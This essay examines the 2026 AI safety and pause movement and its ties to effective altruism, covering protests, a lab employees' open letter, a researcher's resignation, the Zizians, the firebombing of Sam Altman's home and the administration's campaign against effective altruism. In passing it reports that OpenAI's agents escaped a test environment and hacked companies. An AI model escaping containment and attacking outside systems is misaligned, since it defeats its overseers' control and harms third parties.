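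The organisers treated the companies' leaders as open to persuasion and asked them for a promise. Trazzi supported the case by telling reporters that the chief executives themselves said the risk was real. In *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, he invited AI company employees to walk with the protesters to City Hall for a later march. Current employees could therefore belong to this campaign, whatever Elmore thought of their jobs.

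Laboratory employees released an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 people had signed it, all of them employees of companies building frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories presented their work at a laboratory as a reason to listen to them, while Elmore saw it as a reason to distrust them.

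Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the people the marchers had addressed in March, signed the letter. But he and the other signatories asked for the means to slow down without promising to use them. The signatures are also weak evidence of courage, because OpenAI endorsed the letter and Amodei signed it, so most employees risked little by adding their names. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Still, the letter made support for a possible slowdown respectable inside the companies. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought the groundwork had to start early, because it would be too late to begin once a slowdown was needed.

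Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* says that Anthropic's reputation for safety had helped draw him there earlier in the year. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

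Opponents of effective altruism soon used Coxon's resignation for political ends, but his criticism was more limited than theirs. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He asked laboratory researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was "happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. Researchers could make such demands without quitting, so he did not make leaving a laboratory a condition of belonging to the AI safety community.

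In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was doing its best but was not on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. He and Coxon largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Campaigners can take Hubinger's answer as a confession, and colleagues as proof that honest people still work at Anthropic.

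### The Zizians

Members argue about laboratory staff, but many want to keep them in the community. Few want to be associated with the Zizians, a small group that formed around Ziz LaSota, who came out of the Bay Area rationalist scene. The name comes from LaSota's online pseudonym. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, describes the group as linked to six deaths. "Linked" can mean several things, most of which remained unproven in court as of November 2026.

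In January 2025, David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, was killed in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont. Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of killing him, and she could face the death penalty. Agents killed her companion, Felix Bauckholt, in the same shootout. Court records allege that Youngblut fired first and without warning. Her lawyers question the official account of the stop and say agents already knew that Bauckholt's visa was valid, according to *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (NEPM, 2026). *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that the judge, impatient with the slow exchange of evidence, set the next hearing for 23 November.

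Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025. Keays (2026) reports in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* that Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 with murdering her parents. LaSota faces a federal charge of possessing firearms as a fugitive, and in November a judge let her represent herself. Ngo is openly hostile to her in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, but reports that she has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not charged her with any killing. He also links the group to the murder of Curtis Lind, a California landlord who was due to testify against members accused of attacking him in 2022.

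Rationalists had fallen out with LaSota's circle years before the arrests. In November 2019 police in California arrested LaSota and three others during a protest at a retreat connected with the Center for Applied Rationality, and some rationalists later warned one another online that the group was dangerous. These warnings were mainly for people who might meet its members, so they had a use apart from public relations. Gamson's account implies that denials would become louder once reporters arrived.

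After the arrests, Brennan's Asterisk article on rationalist cults did something closer to the opposite. Brennan admitted, in a magazine that outsiders can read, that the Zizians had grown out of the community. One article cannot represent everyone, but this one is a clear exception to Gamson's pattern. Rationalists could truthfully say that LaSota's group had become estranged from them before the killings, but not that it had nothing to do with them.

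### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. They also say he carried a document listing other AI executives' names and addresses. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the document encouraged others to continue his "work".

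Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that his lawyer told reporters he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. She attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and denied that he wished to harm anyone, so she seems to dispute his intent more than his conduct. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

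Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server on Discord under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI responded that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The situation fits Gamson's analysis, because journalists had found an embarrassing connection, and campaigners who want to influence legislators and stand outside company offices had to avoid seeming dangerous. PauseAI's members probably read the statement too, so it also showed them what the group would not tolerate.

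What these groups did before the attack is better evidence of sincerity than the statement itself. Three weeks earlier, the organisers of the March protest had promised a nonviolent march. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation, had also parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of a podcast in which he said that people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories and setting fire to them. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. CAIS parted with him over words alone, which suggests that its objection to violence did not depend on a scandal like the attack. However, CAIS mentioned the "connotation" of his remarks, so it may also have been concerned about how other people would hear them.

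PauseAI's organisational tie to Moreno-Gama looks weak. He posted 34 messages over about two years, or roughly one every three weeks, on a server open to the public. PauseAI was therefore disowning a user rather than a member organisation like the one the International Lesbian and Gay Association expelled. His ideas were closer to PauseAI's. He had published posts about existential risk, and authorities say his writings warned of "impending extinction". PauseAI could reject his alleged methods but not his fear of extinction, because that fear is the reason PauseAI exists.

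### Whether talk of extinction invites violence

Critics think disavowing violence doesn't address the beliefs that can lead to it. They argue that a young man who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may see burning down a house as the lesser evil. Campaigners who tell thousands of people that extinction is near can't choose who hears them, and a single unstable listener could carry out an attack.

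Transformer replies that decades of warnings about climate change, including warnings that it is an existential threat, have not produced the violence against oil executives that this argument predicts. It adds that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because climate campaigners usually describe harm caused by millions of emitters over many decades, whereas some AI campaigners expect everyone to die within years and can name the handful of people they hold responsible.

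Believing that AI could cause human extinction gives someone a reason for arson only if they also think arson would help. A company can replace its chief executive, and its rivals would carry on. Someone in a psychotic episode may not reason so carefully, but in that case the illness, rather than the belief, explains much of the attack. Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in the New Yorker that week was another influence, and he also wrote that fear about AI was justified.

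The Zizian cases are poor evidence for the critics' argument. AI was only one of the group's preoccupations, alongside veganism and anarchist politics, and its members are accused of killing a border agent, a landlord and a member's parents, none of whom was building AI.

### Members unlike the founders

Many people outside the community cheered the attack on Altman's house, some under their own names on Instagram. *The AI safety movement needs normies* connects this reaction to the community's habit of talking to researchers, executives and officials rather than the public. Anger about AI grew anyway, and populist politicians and lone attackers gave it an outlet. The article proposes a coalition that would include graduates who can't find work, parents, neighbours of data centres and women humiliated by deepfakes. A 2025 survey by the organisation Seismic found that women were more than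 twice as concerned about AI as men, but few women work in the field, particularly in technical roles.

Sherman, who now runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, still cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate about AI anyway and will listen to whichever constituencies turn up. Some founders have moved in this direction. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had for years treated persuading the public as a distraction, met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026.

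The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop extinction risk, the one concern that brought the community together. The same Seismic survey partly supports him, since existential risk ranked last among the public's worries in every demographic group. He also thinks a badly run popular movement could waste the community's main assets, which are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. One reader of the article warned that an alliance built on left-wing causes would fail to influence a Republican administration.

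A narrow demand can attract outsiders too. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a second Stop the AI Race march in July 2026. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he would have stayed at home if the theme had been "AI BAD", but that the elegance of the conditional pause had won him over. One writer doesn't represent the public, but his example is a reason not to assume that a broader message always attracts more people.

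A wider membership would change the community's identity as well as its size. In Taylor and Whittier's terms, the group's consciousness would shift, because members would have a new account of what opposes them. For most of its history the community saw the danger as a machine that nobody could control, whereas McCoy describes the underlying disease as "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". That account would be uncomfortable for a community whose largest private funder spends a billionaire's fortune and whose members have friends and partners at the AI companies. The community would also have to keep repudiating violence among people much less attached to its norms. Some potential members responded to the news about Altman's house by asking where to contribute to the suspect's bail.

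## Anthropic's denials and the 2026 campaign against effective altruism

Holly Elmore and other pause campaigners accuse Anthropic's staff of betraying the people who worry about AI. But in September 2026, Trump administration officials attacked the company as the public face of those same people. By then, Anthropic's leaders had been telling journalists for eighteen months that they were not effective altruists.

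### What Anthropic's leaders denied

In a March 2025 Wired article on Anthropic by Steven Levy, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with "that terminology" and had the impression that it was out of date. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps shape the character of its AI model, Claude, said she had met effective altruists there, but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything". Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and the chief executive, also says he is not part of the movement, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*.

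*Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), posted on the EA Forum two days after the Wired article, answered it with a list of ties. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and had shared a house with Holden Karnofsky while advising Open Philanthropy. Askell was the 67th signatory and used to be married to William MacAskill. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, all major donors to effective altruist causes, invested early. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can in theory exercise significant control over the company. Its members at the time were Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism; a former managing director of GiveWell; and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long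 supported.

Someone who says she is not an effective altruist may be denying that she belongs to the movement, that it influences her company, or that she ever had much to do with it. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

Anthropic's leaders have good reason to deny being effective altruists. The movement has no membership roll, so most of the evidence is what people call themselves. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) notes that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Signing a charity pledge more than ten years ago does not settle the matter, as one early signatory has since said that the movement got too stupid for him. The Amodeis do seem to share some of its values. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged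 to give away 80% of their wealth. But he praised the Gates Foundation in the same passage, and rich people gave money away long before effective altruism existed.

Askell's remark about influence is harder to defend. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist, and knows many colleagues who do, wrote on the Forum that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though vastly less so than actual effective altruist organisations. Anthropic also gives the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism a role in its governance. This influence does not amount to control, however. Some of Anthropic's fiercest critics are also effective altruists, and they have not stopped it from building frontier models.

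Critics complained that the two women's answers would lead a reader who knew nothing else to believe they had no past connection with the movement, though neither said so outright. One commenter quoted Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding website, where the couple said they were both excited about effective altruism. Others thought quoting it was unfair. She could have been excited about the idea in 2017 and thought its name outdated in 2025, and marrying an expert didn't make her one. Still, her answer suggested much less familiarity than she must have had.

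burner2 had no objection to the Amodeis' declining the label. The charge was that they had chosen to be evasive about facts that anyone could check, which made it harder to trust them when more was at stake. The post suggested that they could simply say many people at Anthropic were motivated by effective altruist principles. Another member thought that people who take staff and money from a movement without acknowledging it leave less for whoever comes next.

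Defenders replied that the two women had said only 44 words between them, in an article that also described the early investors' links to effective altruism. They added that journalists look for the most damaging quotation. They also argued that sharing origins with a movement does not make a company part of it. A charity with Catholic donors need not be Catholic, and a company that employs many Mormons is different from one that calls itself a Mormon company. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic is an effective altruist company, but burner2 had not made that claim.

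Some effective altruists also wanted more distance from Anthropic for their movement's sake, even though the company's shareholders might soon donate large sums to the movement. One warned that those who expect these donations have a conflict of interest, and might be lenient toward the company or propose policies that suit it. Another guessed that sympathetic shareholders held stock worth between $5 billion and $30 billion, or more. A third wanted to keep Anthropic out of the movement's conferences and job listings because of its part in the AI race.

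Daniela Amodei has since given a more careful answer, comparing the company's position to that of people whose views overlap with a political ideology but who have no political affiliation. With this comparison, she admitted some influence and denied only membership, which is close to what the record supports. Forum members noticed the change, and one attributed it to the ridicule that followed the Wired article.

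### From a slogan to a memo

Hostile writers had connected Anthropic with effective altruism months before the administration's campaign. In February, *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (Orlowski, 2026) presented Claude's "constitution", which sets out how the model should behave, as a product of the movement's "misanthropic" agenda. That month Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that work without human intervention. Peter Singer suggests in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that this refusal may be why the administration later singled the company out.

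On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk broadly agreed with him. President Trump called the warnings a hoax. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he also wrote that the people making them had made the same predictions about climate change and were "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". He promised that the public would soon learn whom they were working for.

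Trump had described a group without naming it, and his officials identified it as effective altruism. By 15 September the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of the president saluting. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Singer points out that Michael never explained what was dystopian about it. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and venture capitalist, said organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

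On the same day, the New York Post wrote about METR, the non-profit that Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator with employee-like access to AI companies. *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026) described its staff as believers in open borders and genderless pronouns. By 17 September the attacks had become a campaign of memes, which *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has called effective altruism "defective altruism" and accused its followers of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

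The longest statement of the case was a memo that circulated in the White House the following week. Axios obtained a copy, and Curi and Caputo (2026) reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. A Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote it with the president in mind, so the term "White House memo", used in some later reports, makes it sound more official than it was. According to Singer, it was titled as an opposition research file on effective altruism.

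The adviser portrayed effective altruists as a fringe, cultish group out of touch with mainstream America, and accused them of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism, rights for "digital minds", and Bankman-Fried.

Most of these charges have some basis in fact. Many effective altruists count a stranger abroad as equal to a neighbour, and some worry about shrimp or the welfare of AI systems. But the adviser misrepresented equal consideration as preference. A donor who buys bed nets for Malawi because a dollar saves more lives there does not value a Malawian above an American. Under the same principles, she should spend that dollar in Ohio if it would save more lives there.

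The memo linked AI safety to effective altruism through an origin story. Its author wrote that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called his family connections "the Anthropic knot". He did not directly attribute the views on abortion or animals to Amodei, but a reader who accepted the rest would associate Amodei's warnings with those views anyway. This is guilt by association, and the history is also shaky. Amodei was an early supporter, but other people founded GiveWell and Giving What We Can. The story also leaves out Altman, who had asked for much the same thing as Amodei.

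The slogan and the memo are both boundary-work, since they place effective altruists outside "Americanism". Unlike Gieryn's scientists, who were defending their own profession, Trump's officials were describing a movement they didn't belong to. They stood to gain freedom for AI companies from regulation that the administration feared would help China. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, Hindustan Times' reprint of an article in The Economist, remarks that such critics "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball".

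People outside the administration also disliked the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. The left-leaning New Republic argues that the philosophy gives the very rich a moral excuse for gathering wealth and power, and says that effective altruists overlap with the "techno-fascist right". The adviser portrays effective altruists as globalists who care too little about Americans, while The New Republic portrays them as helping American billionaires. Each critic chose the description that suited their audience, though both have some basis, since 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left and the movement has depended on a few enormous fortunes.

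### Outsiders draw up the membership list

The critics' strongest argument is about shared funding and personal ties, not effective altruists' concern for shrimp welfare. If the same donors fund the researchers who report a danger, the campaigners who publicise it and the groups that draft the remedy, legislators may mistake one voice for several independent ones, even if nobody is lying.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, tried to show that this had happened in the summer of 2026. It described "a premeditated effort" to use three events to win support for a slowdown: the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Coxon's resignation. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given the letter organisational support. One of Guidelight's leaders had held an EA Forum account since 2015, spoken at an effective altruism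 conference in 2016 and worked at Longview. Encode had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, both of which the Review linked to Tallinn.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the first independent investigation of the attack. The Review found that METR's founder had started an effective altruism society at university, and that Redwood's founder had a Forum account dating from 2014. It listed the jobs the report's authors had held at effective altruist organisations, and reported who was married to whom and who had once dated an FTX executive.

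The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within 15 minutes Encode's general counsel and a well-known AI forecaster had shared the announcement. Coxon had clearly planned the publicity, and some people may have known it was coming. But many whistleblowers talk to a newspaper before going public. The timing doesn't show who helped him or whether he meant what he said, and he could hardly have planned in July for OpenAI's agents to break into another company.

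The other links are numerous, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a researcher looks for five kinds of tie to effective altruism: a past job, a grant, a Forum account, a friendship and a political donation. If each kind applies to 30% of people in AI safety, and the ties are independent, about 17% of people (0.7⁵) would have none. The researcher would find a link for the other 83%, including people who had never coordinated with anyone. Real ties tend to cluster in the same people, so the true share would be lower, but a long list would still be easy to compile.

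Tracing connections through grants and shared housing would also link people who disagree with each other. Effective altruists are divided over pausing AI development, and Open Philanthropy once funded OpenAI. A critic could therefore cite such connections as evidence of a plot to build AI as easily as a plot to stop it.

The conservative blogger DataRepublican announced a map of the entire effective altruism network, calling it their biggest project yet. DataRepublican said people on X had "followed the money" after Coxon's resignation and kept arriving at effective altruism. The blogger described effective altruists as people who treat lives as equal across distance and time, do not always put humans first, sideline theology and tend to work in science and technology. This description has more qualifications than the memo, including an acknowledgment that some effective altruists are religious.

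DataRepublican also argues that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, so effective altruists need only show that the chance is not zero. Because they cannot calculate the distant future, DataRepublican calls the exercise a pretence of knowledge. The Economist raises a similar objection, and it is a serious one for longtermists. It applies much less to people such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, whose estimate of the danger is neither tiny nor about the distant future. DataRepublican suggests that effective altruists may feel obliged to stop AI development by any means necessary. That is hard to reconcile with their role in starting OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Economist says probably sped AI up.

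The Review and DataRepublican use career histories and grant records to draw the group's boundary, rather than to test one that somebody has already drawn. They count anyone with a tie as a member, so every member is certain to have a tie and no evidence could disprove the theory.

Some of the links still matter as possible conflicts of interest, regardless of anyone's views on effective altruism. METR grew out of an organisation run by Paul Christiano, who had shared a home with Dario Amodei and was among the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust, according to the summary of the New York Post's findings by Arvinte (2026), in *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI*. A government that wanted METR to inspect Anthropic would be right to ask about these ties.

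### How effective altruists answered

Effective altruism has no leader or official spokesperson, so nobody had the job of answering for its members. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that he liked it that way, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the central figure in the memo's account, kept his distance from the movement.

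Peter Singer defended effective altruism under his own name. He had at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. His reply was mostly about charity. He wrote that donors had given more than $2.6 billion to the organisations GiveWell recommends, and that GiveWell estimates this will save over 340,000 lives. He also cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, of whom 61% would spend the movement's resources on the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He added that he had never been an AI doomer and had often criticised the attention some members gave to extinction.

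Singer's figures are good evidence against the view that effective altruists care only about AI. But he also divided the movement in two and placed himself on the more respectable side. He then partly withdrew this distinction by arguing that AI could do enormous harm soon enough that controlling it was no longer a long-term cause.

The Centre for Effective Altruism chose to explain the movement publicly. Robinson told AFP that its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and that he saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because people were now curious. He accepted that AI safety got the most emphasis but said it was false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health had received much more money for years. This was a bolder response than dropping the name, as many members had done after FTX collapsed. However, Robinson was awkwardly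 placed to argue for a separate identity because he had been one of Anthropic's trustees in March 2025.

At the movement's New York conference in October, AFP also met Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit. He denied that effective altruists are all alike and called theirs "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", meaning that people could interpret the same values differently. But Polletta and Jasper count a moral connection with a wider community as part of collective identity, and Wijesinghe was describing such a connection at a gathering of people who shared it. Lesbian feminists in the 1970s also organised around values. His distinction makes more sense as a refusal to let outsiders say what members must believe.

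Polletta and Jasper argue that even an imposed identity needs some acceptance from the people it is applied to, and Trump's officials got very little. Singer, Robinson and Wijesinghe accepted the name, which they had used for years, but rejected the officials' description, while Amodei rejected the name itself. The officials had added the claim that AI safety and effective altruism were one group, and nobody quoted in these exchanges agreed with it.

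A label can harm people who don't identify with it, because only those who use it need to believe it. Axios noted that the attacks worried investors as Anthropic prepared to go public. The attacks may have changed less inside the White House. When Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump months before the memo, officials advised against it. One later explained that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

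### Whether the label changed anything

Americans were worried about AI before the campaign and remained so afterwards. In an Ipsos poll published in March 2026, which Singer cites, 66% agreed that AI development should slow down. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The pollsters asked different questions, so the first two figures cannot show whether opinion changed between the polls.

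*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that the campaign may have backfired, because anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since it began. It cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Soon afterwards, 73% told Quinnipiac University that they worried about future AI systems threatening human survival, as El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. Yet only 33% saw a *high* risk of extinction in an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A gap of 40 points among polls taken so close together must come largely from the wording, so fear of AI could appear to rise or fall sharply depending on which two polls are compared.

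Even a real change would be hard to attribute to the campaign. Coxon resigned and the chief executives issued their warnings in the same weeks, and far more people probably noticed those events than a dispute over a philosophy. Fewer Republicans than Democrats saw a high risk of extinction (24% against 40%). That gap could reflect Trump's influence, but also an older difference between the parties or people's general tendency to side with their own party's president.

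All these polls measured opinion of AI, not of effective altruists. When Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans in early 2025, hardly any could explain effective altruism. Repeating that survey could show whether more people now recognise the name and whether Republicans like effective altruism less, but no such comparison seems to have appeared by December 2026.

The evidence on participation is equally thin. Robinson said the movement was "on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the New York conference, but AFP gives no figures, and Robinson, as head of the Centre, has good reason to sound optimistic. Participation had already started to grow again in 2025, so high attendance a month after the Pentagon's post is little evidence of the post's effect.

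Even less is known about whether the campaign led anyone to adopt or drop the label "effective altruist". Dario Amodei was already denying membership before it started. Conference-goers who call themselves effective altruists to a reporter are the least likely to have been deterred, and someone at a Washington policy group who quietly removed the term from her biography would have had good reason not to tell AFP.
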